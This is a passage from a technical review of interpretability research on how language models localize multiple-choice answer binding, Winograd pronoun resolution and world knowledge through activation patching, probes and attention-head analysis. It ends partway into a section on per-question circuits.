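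Later models have learned the format at much smaller sizes. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo 0724 7B, an open model whose training checkpoints are public, went from near chance to nearly 100% on letter questions about colours between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. It still performed poorly on harder benchmarks at that point. Mueller and colleagues found that even Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all the colour questions correctly. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers know best, scored 30% on the same questions even when they counted only the four letters as possible answers, so the format is unsuitable for studying it.

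Binding can also fail when the letters are unusual. Mueller and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D in ARC Easy with random letters such as D, H, M and E, and let the models generate answers freely. Accuracy fell from 93% to 86% for Llama-3.1 8B, from 79% to 57% for Gemma-2 2B, and from 73% to 26% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The science questions were the same in both versions, so the losses come from the format.

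### Patching between two orders of the same options

The letter format made a patching experiment on HellaSwag possible. Wiegreffe and colleagues used 1,000 HellaSwag items, 1,000 MMLU items, and a synthetic task called Colors, which has 105 test questions like the one about corn. Each Colors question states the answer, so the model only has to find the letter beside it. Every model they tested could name the colour when asked for the word, so any errors in the letter version come from the format.

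They wrote each question in four versions, one for each position of the right answer, and usually put three solved examples in front of it. The main patching experiment used two of these versions. In one, the right answer is A. In the other, the same options appear in a different order and the right answer is B. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly in both versions.
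2. Run the version with answer B and store the residual stream at the last token after every layer.
3. Run the version with answer A, but overwrite the residual stream at the last token after one layer with the stored value.
4. Record the scores of the four letters, and repeat for every layer.

Patching at the final layer has to produce B, because the next-token prediction is computed from that state alone, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which patching changes the answer. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching layer 24 switched the predicted letter from A to B on both Colors and HellaSwag. Patching earlier layers left it at A, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag.

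Wiegreffe and colleagues then patched attention and MLP outputs separately and found that the effect at layer 24 came from attention. They patched the heads one by one on a subset of HellaSwag and traced the effect to a single head. This result from a commonsense benchmark is a very precise localization by the standards of circuit research.

They also used vocabulary projection, which multiplies an intermediate state by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it would predict at that stage. The right letter gained most at layers 26 and 29, with one to four heads per layer contributing visibly. At layer 29, the MLP raised the scores of all four letters, while attention separated the right one from the others. MMLU showed a similar pattern, but the patching results cover only Colors and HellaSwag. Vocabulary projection doesn't test whether a state affects the output. The Llama and Qwen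 models also showed much the same pattern across datasets, though at different layers.

The overlap with Colors is the main reason not to treat layer 24 as a site of commonsense reasoning. A model can find "yellow" in a list without knowing or inferring anything about corn. If the same layer is decisive for both Colors and HellaSwag, it most likely handles the step they share, getting from a chosen option to its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly conclude that the same mechanisms promote answer letters regardless of task difficulty.

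The experiment's design supports the same conclusion. Both versions of a HellaSwag item contain the same context and endings, and the same ending is right. If the state at the last token represented only the content of the right ending, it would be nearly the same in both runs and patching it would have almost no effect, whereas a state that represented "second option" or "B" would differ between them. The model judged the endings at least partly at earlier positions, which this experiment did not patch.

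The head at layer 24 may still use knowledge of everyday events on HellaSwag and word matching on Colors. But both would have to reach it in a form that a single head can use, such as a signal that a particular option is right. Other components would then have determined the answer, and the head would be reading their result.

Results with other symbols suggest that Olmo finds the answer's position and its letter in separate steps. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. Patching from a prompt with letters to one with numbers, while keeping the right answer in the same place, also had its decisive effect at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol found there.

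Lieberum and colleagues had found a related mechanism in Chinchilla 70B in 2023. They chose six MMLU topics on which the model did well and looked for components that act directly on the logits of the four letters. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 at once from a question with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's performance.

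The heads that Lieberum and colleagues found most interesting, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. In a model that reads left to right, the letter C comes before the text of option C, so the state at C contains nothing about that text. The head therefore has to receive the information that, say, the third option is right, and then find the third label. On MMLU, three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, were enough to do this. Those dimensions partly encode "Nth item in a list". With random capital letters as labels, the same dimensions recovered only a third to half of the loss, so part of the mechanism is specific to A, B, C and D.

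The 45 components were also largely the same on questions that required only finding a matching token. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this symbolic side of the task and left knowledge retrieval to future work. Unlike Wiegreffe and colleagues, they patched between different questions, so the subject matter changed along with the letter. They still found components for letters, because their score measured only how the four letters compared with one another.

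### Circuits for school science questions

Mueller and colleagues included two multiple-choice tasks in MIB, their comparison of localization methods. One is an expanded version of the colour questions, and the other is ARC, which they divide into Easy and Challenge questions. The counterfactuals for ARC change only the format. One item asks how a tiger gets its stripes:

- Original: option A credits the tiger's environment, B its food, C its offspring and D its parents. The answer is D.
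- New order: food moves up to A, parents to B, environment down to C and offspring to D. The answer is B.
- New labels: the original order under 1, 2, 3 and 4. The answer is 4.

Other versions use random letters, with or without a new order. Mueller and colleagues left out counterfactuals that change the meaning because ARC questions vary too much in content and share no template. PIQA presents the same obstacle, and the letter format avoids it by using a different comparison.

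EAP-IG-inputs, the most accurate method overall, refines the gradient estimate of patching effects. A single gradient can give a poor estimate when the score changes nonlinearly between the two inputs, so EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs' embeddings. The table again shows distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

| Model | Indirect objects | Colour questions | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
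|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.08 | not run | not run |
| Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Llama's circuits are worse for ARC Easy than for indirect objects, and worse still for ARC Challenge. Much of the gap between indirect objects and the ARC questions probably comes from the multiple-choice format rather than the knowledge required. The colour questions are also multiple-choice but require no knowledge, and Llama's circuits for them are slightly worse than its circuits for ARC Easy. Gemma's circuits are equally good for ARC Easy and indirect objects. The Challenge questions may add some difficulty of their own, but Llama also answers only 79% of them correctly, compared with 93% of the Easy ones, and a weaker preference for the right letter could make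 a circuit harder to find.

The results also depend on the unit of analysis. When Mueller and colleagues selected individual dimensions of component outputs instead of connections between components, Llama's distance on both parts of ARC was 0.67 to 0.69, barely better than random. They attribute this approach's poor results to how it counts size, because including a component also includes all of its outgoing connections.

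The components in a good ARC circuit depend on which part of the format changes between the two prompts. If only the labels change, the four answers stay in place, so a component that evaluates them has much the same output in both prompts and patching can't detect it. Changing the order reveals more, because option B is then "from its food" in one prompt and "from its parents" in the other. A component that evaluates the answer at each position would have a different output and could enter the circuit, but so could any component that responds to the answers' wording or position. The distance score doesn't distinguish between these components, so even a perfect score wouldn't identify the ones that use the fact that stripes are inherited.

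In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested whether the network follows a causal model, a simple algorithm that first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the symbol at that position. Transferring the position from one input to another should have a different effect from transferring the symbol. Suppose the base input is the original tiger question, whose answer is D, and the counterfactual lists the answers under D, H, M and E, with "from its parents" second, so its answer is H. Transferring the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer B, the second label in the base input, while transferring the symbol should make it answer H.

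Mueller and colleagues searched the residual stream for directions that behave in these ways. Their best method, distributed alignment search, learns the directions by training on the causal model's predictions. On ARC Easy, transferring the position produced the predicted answer 84% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 88% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. Transferring the symbol did so 99% of the time in Llama and 94% in Gemma. In Gemma, the position appeared in the middle layers, first at the label of the right answer and later at the last token.

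This is good evidence that language models use a pointer to one of the options, but the causal model doesn't explain how they set the pointer. It represents the step from question to position, including the reasoning about tigers, as a lookup table that assigns each question a number from 1 to 4. Mueller and colleagues chose this so they could focus on how the language model retrieves the symbol.

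### Deciding on an option before naming its letter

To find where models make the decision, researchers have to look at tokens before the last one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) does this with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 2,365 ARC Easy questions and 100 colour questions. The colour questions say "this object" instead of naming the object, so that a model can't draw on facts such as the colour of bananas.

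Much of Wong and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained one kind of probe on the activations at the line break after each option, to predict whether the model would select that option. On ARC Easy questions that the probe hadn't seen, its predictions were weak in early layers and strong from the middle layers on. Without further training, the same probe ranked the right colour first in every colour question, over a wide range of middle and late layers.

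Another probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". At the opening bracket just before the letter, it succeeded only in late layers. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the answer texts in place. After the last option, the probe still identified the position of the chosen text, not its new letter. Near the output, it identified the new letter instead. They conclude that the models select an option soon after reading the list and attach a letter to it later.

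A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also patched the directions that the probes had found. Patching the directions for the winning option had a negligible effect after the last option and at the word "Answer", but the effect rose sharply at the final opening bracket. A probe can therefore read the winner early, but there is no sign that changing this early information changes the answer. Later heads may get the information from the individual options instead, or the model may store it in several places, so that altering one makes no difference. The probe may also have found directions that only correlate with the ones the model uses.

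The probe for individual options gave a more positive result. In a hypothetical item, option A is "white" and correct, and a counterfactual version swaps it with "black", option C, so that C is correct. Wong and colleagues patched the value along the single direction their probe had learned, at the line breaks after these two options. They copied values either between options with the same letter or between options with the same text, and measured how much of the original letter's logit this restored.

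| What differs between the prompts | Values copied between | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters trade places | Same letter | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Letters trade places | Same text | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Texts trade places | Same letter | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Texts trade places | Same text | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues interpret this as a signal tied to the letter, which later attention may use to connect the winning option to its symbol. A simpler mark meaning "this option is right" would produce nearly the same pattern. Copying between options with the same text moves the mark from "white" to "white", which already has it, so little should change. Copying between options with the same letter puts the mark on "black", which is now option A, and removes it from "white". If later layers rely on the mark, the model should move towards A, as both models did.

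On either interpretation, this is the closest these studies come to localizing the decision. A single direction at the end of an option affects which letter the model outputs, substantially in Llama and less in Qwen. The patching shows where the verdict on an option is available and that later computation uses it, but not how the model reached it. Wong and colleagues intervened on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier components, so they didn't identify the heads or MLP layers that write the signal. They leave the role of attention heads to future work.

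The transfer to colour questions limits the claim further, because the direction that identifies the right answer about tigers also identifies the option that repeats a word from the question. It is therefore a general signal for the chosen option, whatever the reason for the choice. A model that picked an ending from its wording alone could produce the same signal.

The 2023 study of Chinchilla has a similar gap. In a preliminary analysis, Lieberum and colleagues found "content gatherer" heads, which attend from the last token to the text of the right answer and pass information to the "correct letter" heads. The most prominent had the largest total effect of any component they patched individually. But a content gatherer head can attend to the right text only if something distinguishes that text from the other three answers, and the components that supply this information are still unknown.

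Isolating them would require a counterfactual that changes only the question and keeps the options, their order and their letters the same. This is easy to write for the colour task. If the options are gray, black, white and pink, changing "Salmon meat is pink" to "Salmon meat is black" moves the answer from D to B. HellaSwag does not pair its contexts with alternatives that change the answer in this way.

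## Winograd schemas: a benchmark that comes in pairs

Winograd schemas contain the second input that HellaSwag and PIQA lack. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", the pronoun refers to Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes it refer to George. The names and the situation stay the same, so an experimenter can copy activations between the two sentences without writing a new question.

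Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on 200 pairs in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. In psycholinguistics, a situation model is what a reader constructs from a text, including facts that the text leaves unstated. A reader who learns that Paul tried to call George expects to hear whether Paul succeeded, and may wonder whether George was free. "Successful" and "available" pick out different people only in combination with "tried to call", and Yamakoshi and colleagues wanted to find out how a model combines these distant words.

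Most of their results concern the largest version of ALBERT, a masked language model from around 2020. Masked language models fill in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of the gap. ALBERT can therefore use "successful" when it processes the pronoun, whereas a GPT-style model hasn't reached that word yet. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" at that position, so they didn't need to add a question. For the 28 of 200 items in which a candidate was longer than one token, they hid several positions and averaged the log-probabilities.

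### Choosing the pairs

Even here, Yamakoshi and colleagues could not use most of the benchmark material, and they ended up with 38 pairs from WSC and 162 from WinoGrande. They found only 1,361 intact pairs in the 9,248 sentences of WinoGrande's filtered training set, so about 70% of the sentences had no twin. That is far more than the third reported for the filtered core as a whole, though the two counts may use different definitions of a pair.

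They then kept only pairs in which both candidates came before the pronoun, the deciding word came after it, and the verb after the pronoun was visibly singular or plural. They also adjusted the wording where the two sentences had different numbers of tokens. About 12% of the intact WinoGrande pairs remained.

The fixed order let them average over sentences that otherwise had little in common. They gave every word a role: deciding word, candidate, hidden pronoun, following verb, or "rest" for everything else. They could then compare the same role across all pairs, much as Haklay and colleagues later did with labelled spans. Each item had four versions:

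- Context cue: "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful" or "wasn't available".
- Context and syntax cue: "They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful" or "wasn't available".
- Syntax cue only: the same sentences as in the second version, but with "successful" and "available" hidden too.
- Synonyms: "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't accessible" or "wasn't available", which both refer to George.

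The syntax cue is a useful control because it lets a model find the referent by matching a plural verb to a plural noun, without knowing anything about phone calls. If the same components played the same role with either cue, the experiment would have located components that resolve pronouns in general.

### Getting both sentences right

Accuracy on single sentences can hide a complete failure to use the deciding word. A model that always answers "Paul" gets one of the two phone call sentences right, so it scores 50%. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore scored whole pairs. Let N₁ be the right noun for sentence 1 and N₂ the right noun for sentence 2. A pair is strictly correct if the model prefers the right noun in both:

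P(N₁ | sentence 1) > P(N₂ | sentence 1) and P(N₂ | sentence 2) > P(N₁ | sentence 2)

It is weakly correct if the preference at least shifts in the right direction:

P(N₁ | sentence 1) / P(N₂ | sentence 1) > P(N₁ | sentence 2) / P(N₂ | sentence 2)

Suppose a model makes "Paul" six times as likely as "George" when the sentence ends in "successful", and twice as likely when it ends in "available". The pair is weakly correct because the ratio fell, but not strictly correct because the model still chooses "Paul" when the sentence ends in "available". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on the strict criterion, and one that flips a coin for each sentence would average 25%. Chance on the weak criterion is 50%.

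| Model | Context cue, strict | Context cue, weak | Syntax cue only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| ALBERT xlarge | 18.5% | 59.5% | 90.0% |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 51.0% | no figure | no figure |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 67.3% | no figure | no figure |
| People | 94.1% | no figure | no figure |

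The largest ALBERT was strictly correct on 63 pairs and weakly correct on 163. On the 100 pairs that were only weakly correct, changing the deciding word moved the model's preference in the right direction, but not far enough to change its answer. GPT-4 did better, but the researchers had no access to its internals, so they had to ask it a question about each sentence and code its written replies. Its scores therefore aren't fully comparable with the others.

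### Following the cue through ALBERT

The experiment used activation patching in both directions, which Yamakoshi and colleagues call an interchange intervention. They measured how much each swap changed the preference for the right noun. If y is the probability of the right noun divided by the probability of the wrong one, the effect is an odds ratio:

E = y(before the swap) / y(after the swap)

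For example, if "Paul" is four times as likely as "George" before the swap and half as likely after it, E is 8 and log E is about 2.1. When both candidates are single tokens, log y is the logit difference, so log E measures how far the logit difference falls. A positive value means the original state helped the model reach the right answer. The formula doesn't divide by the full gap between the two sentences, so a statistically significant effect may still account for only a small share of the model's preference.

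The main analysis covers only pairs that ALBERT got strictly right both with the context cue and with the syntax cue alone. The t-tests have 57 degrees of freedom, which implies 58 pairs, or 29% of the dataset. This restriction is reasonable for a study of successful behaviour, and the layer-by-layer effects were similar on pairs that ALBERT got only weakly right.

The researchers first swapped the whole state at one word in one of the model's 12 layers. Swapping the deciding word's state in the early layers reversed the prediction, as expected, because this is almost the same as changing the word. This effect began to fade around layer 9, where swaps at the candidate nouns began to affect the prediction. In one example sentence, swaps at "tried to call" and at a comma had effects in earlier layers, possibly because the model collects information about the whole phrase there.

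With the syntax cue, swaps at the hidden pronoun had by far the largest effect from about layer 7. With the context cue, swaps at the candidate nouns still had a larger effect than swaps at the pronoun as late as layer 11. With both cues, swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect from the same layer as with the syntax cue alone, so ALBERT may rely on the syntax cue when it is available.

Swapping states between synonymous sentences had no significant effect at any layer. Changing a word therefore produces the effects only if it also alters the referent. Yamakoshi and colleagues report this result for whole layers but not for separate heads.

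Next they swapped the outputs of individual attention heads. To see what a head was moving, they also swapped its queries, keys and values separately. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are what it brings back. Of ALBERT's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and at one kind of position, after correction for multiple tests. Eleven of them passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001). From five representative heads, the researchers reconstructed a rough path:

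1. Heads 8 and 11 move information from the deciding word to neutral words elsewhere in the sentence.
2. Heads 45 and 53 bring it to the two candidate nouns.
3. In the final layer, head 60 attends from the hidden pronoun to one of the candidates, which determines the prediction.

Some of these heads also had effects in the syntax condition, but the pattern across layers was different. In an example sentence, head 8 mostly carried information directly from the verb to the pronoun. Across the dataset, many heads had effects specific to the context cue in earlier layers, especially on the rest of the sentence, while effects specific to the syntax cue were often at the pronoun.

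### How much of a circuit this is

These results do localize something, because particular heads have consistent effects across 58 pairs about different objects and events. If ALBERT handled each schema differently, head 60 would be unlikely to stand out so clearly. The model seems to have at least a shared way of moving a cue to the nouns and selecting one of them.

However, the 23 heads don't meet the usual definition of a circuit, because nobody has shown that they can do the task on their own. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Yamakoshi and colleagues instead swapped one site at a time, which they explain miscounts in two ways. If two heads only work together, swapping either one removes the effect, so both get full credit. If either head can do the job alone, swapping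 one changes nothing, so the method misses both. Testing all combinations would fix this, but there are far too many to test.

In ALBERT, 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect, but the share could be very different in an ordinary model. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so head 8 in layer 6 is the same head as head 8 in layer 10. The researchers chose ALBERT partly because this lets them follow one head through the whole network. An ordinary model with 12 layers and 64 heads in each would have 768 separate heads.

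The order of the steps is less certain than the list suggests. In Yamakoshi and colleagues' summary, the information reaches the rest of the sentence before the hidden pronoun, but swaps at the pronoun become significant at layer 6, one layer before swaps at the rest of the sentence. The researchers also cite an effect for head 8 at the deciding word in layer 10, and one for head 45 at the candidates earlier, in layer 8. A head that runs in every layer can act more than once, so neither detail rules out the path, but the information may well take several routes in parallel. The researchers call their graph preliminary.

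The effects within the neutral words, grouped as "rest", fall on different words in different sentences. Their average can therefore show that the cue passes through some other part of the sentence, but not that a comma has the same role in every item. Final periods and the special tokens at the beginning and end of the input had no consistent effect.

For commonsense reasoning, the most important limitation is that both sentences contain "tried to call", so the model has the same reason in each to connect Paul with success and George with availability. Swapping a state at the comma could transfer the word "successful", the idea that the caller's success is at issue, or just the answer "Paul". The experiment can't distinguish these because all three differ between the runs. It shows where the model carries information from the cue, but not where it applies its knowledge about phone calls.

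A third sentence could help, such as "Paul missed calls from George as he wasn't available". Here "he" refers to Paul, while in the original "available" sentence it refers to George. If copying a state from the new sentence into the original changed the answer, the state would have to contain more than the deciding word, which is the same in both. Winograd schemas don't come with such sentences, so someone would have to write one for each pair.

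The head-by-head analysis also leaves out the MLP layers. Swapping the attention outputs of all layers up to a given point largely reproduced the effects of swapping whole states, as expected, since only attention moves information between positions. But once the information from "successful" and "tried to call" has reached the same position, the MLP layers could still do much of the computation that combines it.

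### Word association as a rival explanation

A model could also solve some pairs without combining the cue with the situation. Yamakoshi and colleagues give the example of a hidden noun that "was tasty". A model would prefer "pie" to "boat" regardless of the rest of the sentence. If ALBERT's answers came from such preferences, the 23 heads would be carrying word associations to the nouns.

The synonym control doesn't rule this out, because "accessible" and "available" have similar associations and would favour the same noun. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore ran another check in their appendix. They took ALBERT's embedding of the deciding word, before any layer had processed it, and chose the candidate whose embedding was more similar. This method got 15.5% of the pairs right, or 16.5% with another measure of similarity. It solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved.

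The check makes the crudest associations an unlikely explanation for most of the results. It doesn't test for associations that depend on more than one word or that only emerge in later layers. A more demanding test would give the model just the last clause, with the pronoun hidden, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two candidates. If the model preferred the right noun for both versions of the clause, it wouldn't need the rest of the sentence to choose correctly.

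Pairs with two personal names are probably better evidence than pairs with two objects. The word "available" by itself doesn't favour George over Paul. In another item, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until one of them is empty or full, and "empty" and "full" might be associated differently with bottles and cups. Separate results for names and objects would show whether the path depends on such associations.

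The comparison with the syntax cue is also imperfect, because the two cues differ in more than the kind of information they require. The verb that reveals singular or plural comes right after the pronoun, while "successful" and "available" come later, which may partly explain the more direct path. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since matching a verb to a noun is more regular than working out who was available. ALBERT got 88.5% of the pairs strictly right with the syntax cue, almost three times as many as with the context cue.

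RoBERTa large provides some support, since it showed a similar pattern across layers. In every model that Yamakoshi and colleagues tested, information moved from the deciding word to the pronoun. Only the larger models also had the route through the candidates and the rest of the sentence. But RoBERTa large was strictly correct on only 25 pairs (12.5%). For its head-by-head results, the researchers also selected the head with the strongest statistical effect in each layer, which makes a matching pattern easier to find.

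### Reading answers from attention

Earlier attempts to find commonsense reasoning in attention heads looked at where the heads attended, without changing anything. Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used BERT base, which has 144 heads. For each head, they compared the attention between the pronoun and each of the two candidates, and credited only the larger value to its candidate. They chose the candidate with the larger total over all heads as the answer.

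The method scored 60.3% on the 273 WSC sentences, where chance is 50%, about three points above the result cited as the previous best. This suggests that the attention pattern contains some information about the referent, but the method treats every head alike, so it doesn't identify which heads matter.

Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, tried to find the useful heads. They collected 3,961 Winograd schemas in English, French, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese, and trained a linear classifier that weights each head by how well the difference in its attention to the two candidates predicts the answer. They trained it on one language and tested it on the others. From the 384 heads of XLM-R Large, a multilingual model, they then picked the five with the highest average rank across the six languages.

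| Heads available | Classifier trained on English | Classifier trained on French | Klein and Nabi's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 384 | 66.7% | 63.6% | 56.2% |
| Five shared heads | 66.3% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| Five random heads | 63.9% | 59.0% | 56.6% |

Tikhonov and Ryabinin conclude that a small set of heads specializes in "universal commonsense reasoning". The first column makes this look doubtful, because five random heads come within 2.4 points of the selected ones. The last column is better evidence that the selected heads are unusual, since they add more than nine points to a score that has no trained weights, while random heads barely change it. However, the ranking used classifiers trained on every language, so the choice of heads already depended on labelled examples from the test languages.

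Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only show that attention correlates with the answer. A head might attend to the right noun after other components have identified it, and its output might have no effect on the prediction. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) found, for example, that some heads in translation models attended to the noun a pronoun referred to without affecting accuracy.

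### Patching stereotypes instead of knowledge

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had already intervened on attention heads using sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. They used GPT-2, which reads from left to right, and took their prompts from WinoBias and Winogender, two similar tests of gender bias. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which would make "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which would make her the farmer.

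This arrangement avoids the problem of a deciding word that comes after the pronoun, because the deciding words are now the answers. The second input replaces "she" with "he". Vig and colleagues scored each prompt by the ratio

y = P("was screaming") / P("was caring")

and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities for continuations of several words. The total effect of changing the pronoun is y(he) / y(she) − 1. To find the part that passes through one head, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it had with "he":

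indirect effect = y(she, with the head's attention from "he") / y(she) − 1

In GPT-2 small, the effect was concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. Changing ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the three strongest heads attended to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person. A randomly initialized model showed no such concentration.

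Ten heads out of 144 is a small number, but the effect they match is also small. Changing the pronoun raised the ratio by 25% on average in GPT-2 small. For a single prompt, that would be a change of about 0.22 in log odds, compared with a mean logit difference of 3.56 for indirect objects. The 25% is an average over 87 of 160 WinoBias examples, after the researchers removed those with a negative or very small total effect; without this filter, the average was 11.5%. Many heads also had effects in the opposite direction, so ten heads that raise the ratio can match the total effect without including every head that contributes.

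The prompt also gives the model no basis for a correct answer, because nothing before the gap indicates whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer. The experiment therefore localizes a preference based on gender stereotypes, not the use of everyday knowledge to resolve a pronoun correctly. Haklay and colleagues' later work on a WinoBias circuit did the same.

Vig and colleagues found a similar concentration in two other left-to-right models. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads with one way of scoring the continuations but not with another. Masked models like BERT-large have no single obvious way to score an answer of several words, so the apparent location of the effect depended on the choice of scoring method. *What Changed?* (2022), which applied Vig and colleagues' method to GPT-2 and versions fine-tuned to reduce bias, found the top heads in different layers in different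 models.

### Pronoun circuits in left-to-right models

Nobody appears to have published a repetition of the ALBERT experiment on a left-to-right model, even though almost all current language models are of this kind. The repetition couldn't be exact, because both candidate nouns in Yamakoshi and colleagues' sentences come before the deciding word, and a left-to-right model can't send information back to earlier words. Information from the deciding word therefore can't reach the pronoun through the candidates.

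The closest recent work avoids this by having the model predict the pronoun as the next word. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural continuation. The second input replaces "sister" with "bike", which makes "her" more likely because people don't usually wave at bikes. They generated 300 prompts of each kind, all of equal length and with single-token nouns, and kept a prompt of the first kind only if the model predicted "them".

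They copied activations from the bike prompt into the sister prompt and measured how much the probability of "them" fell. In Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from 2025, they found three groups of heads:

- A head in layer 13 links pronouns in the prompt to the people they refer to.
- Heads in the middle layers, most clearly one in layer 17, attend to "Mary and her sister" as a phrase and pass information on.
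- Two heads in layer 23 attend to both women before "them", but mainly to Mary in the bike prompt.

Dang and colleagues found comparable heads in Qwen3 0.6B and GPT-2 medium. They don't claim to have found the complete circuit. A late MLP layer also had a strong effect, and they don't know what it does. They measured the probability of "them" rather than its logit difference from "her", so a head could score well by making some unrelated continuation more likely.

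This task uses a little world knowledge, since the model has to treat a sister and a bike differently. But the same distinction between people and objects decides every item, and the sentences all follow templates. In these respects, the task is much closer to indirect object identification than to Winograd schemas, where one pair depends on who answers a phone and the next on what happens to a cup when someone pours water into it.

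*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) covers a task that requires even less knowledge. The text gives the pronoun for a person in some occupation, and the model has to use it again later, possibly after another person's pronoun has appeared. Removing a small set of heads that copy whole words as concepts caused large drops in accuracy, while removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The model only has to copy the pronoun from the text, so these heads don't need to supply any fact that the text leaves out.

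## World knowledge spread across components and across questions

The fact needed to answer a benchmark question usually differs from one question to the next, unlike in the templated sentences used to find the pronoun circuits. An experimenter who averages patching effects over such questions may therefore find no component with a much larger effect than the rest.

A flat average has at least three possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the model spreads its knowledge thinly over the whole network. The model may use a few components for each question, but different ones each time. It may use many components for every question. Or it may use a few components that have backups, so that removing any single one changes little.

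### A toy model with 1,000 components

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and its score on a question is 1 when its preference for the right answer is intact and 0 when it has no preference. Each question depends on five components, and removing any one of them lowers the score by 0.2.

If every question depends on the same five, the averaged map is easy to read. Those five show a mean effect of 0.2 and the other 995 show nothing. But if each question depends on five components drawn at random, any given component matters for only 5 questions in every 1,000. Its mean effect is

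0.2 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.001

and this holds for all 1,000 components. The map is flat even though every question has a small, clear circuit.

A model that uses all 1,000 components on every question, each with an effect of 0.001, produces the same flat map. Backup components can also hide a circuit. Suppose all questions again share five components, but when the experimenter removes one, its backup makes up 99.5% of the loss. The measured effect of each component falls from 0.2 to 0.001, which most experimenters would take for noise.

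| How the model works | Averaged map | Map of one question | Removing that question's top five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same five components for every question | Five at 0.2, the rest at 0 | The same five at 0.2 | Costs 1.0 on every question |
| Five different components for each question | About 0.001 everywhere | Five at 0.2, the rest at 0 | Costs 1.0 on that question and almost nothing on others |
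| All 1,000 components for every question | 0.001 everywhere | 0.001 everywhere | Costs 0.005 |
| Same five components, each with a backup | Five at 0.001, the rest at 0 | Five at 0.001, the rest at 0 | Costs 0.005, but 1.0 if the five backups go too |

Maps of single questions show whether the components change from question to question, but they can't distinguish knowledge spread across many components from a circuit with backups. Making that distinction requires joint ablation, in which the experimenter removes several components at once. Choosing which components to remove together is hard, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. Patching in the restoring direction can help narrow the search, because it can detect components one at a time even when they have backups.

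Small peaks in an averaged map can also be misleading. If each question depends on five random components and the sample has 500 questions, a typical component matters for two or three of them. By chance, a few will matter for eight or more, which gives them a mean effect of about 0.003. These components will rank highest, but a new sample of questions would put different ones at the top. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the dataset is an easy way to detect this.

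Real models probably combine these arrangements. Suppose two of the five components handle something all the questions share, such as turning a chosen option into a letter, and the other three vary with the subject. The averaged map then has two sharp peaks at 0.2 and a floor of about 0.0006. The experimenter would report a clean localization, but it would locate the components that handle the format. This may have happened with layer 24 in Wiegreffe and colleagues' HellaSwag experiment.

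### Maps of single questions

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for a separate circuit for each question. Their main example is Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which has 386,713 connections between components. On questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, a circuit with about 5,000 of these connections (1.3%) recovered roughly 60% of the model's behaviour on average.

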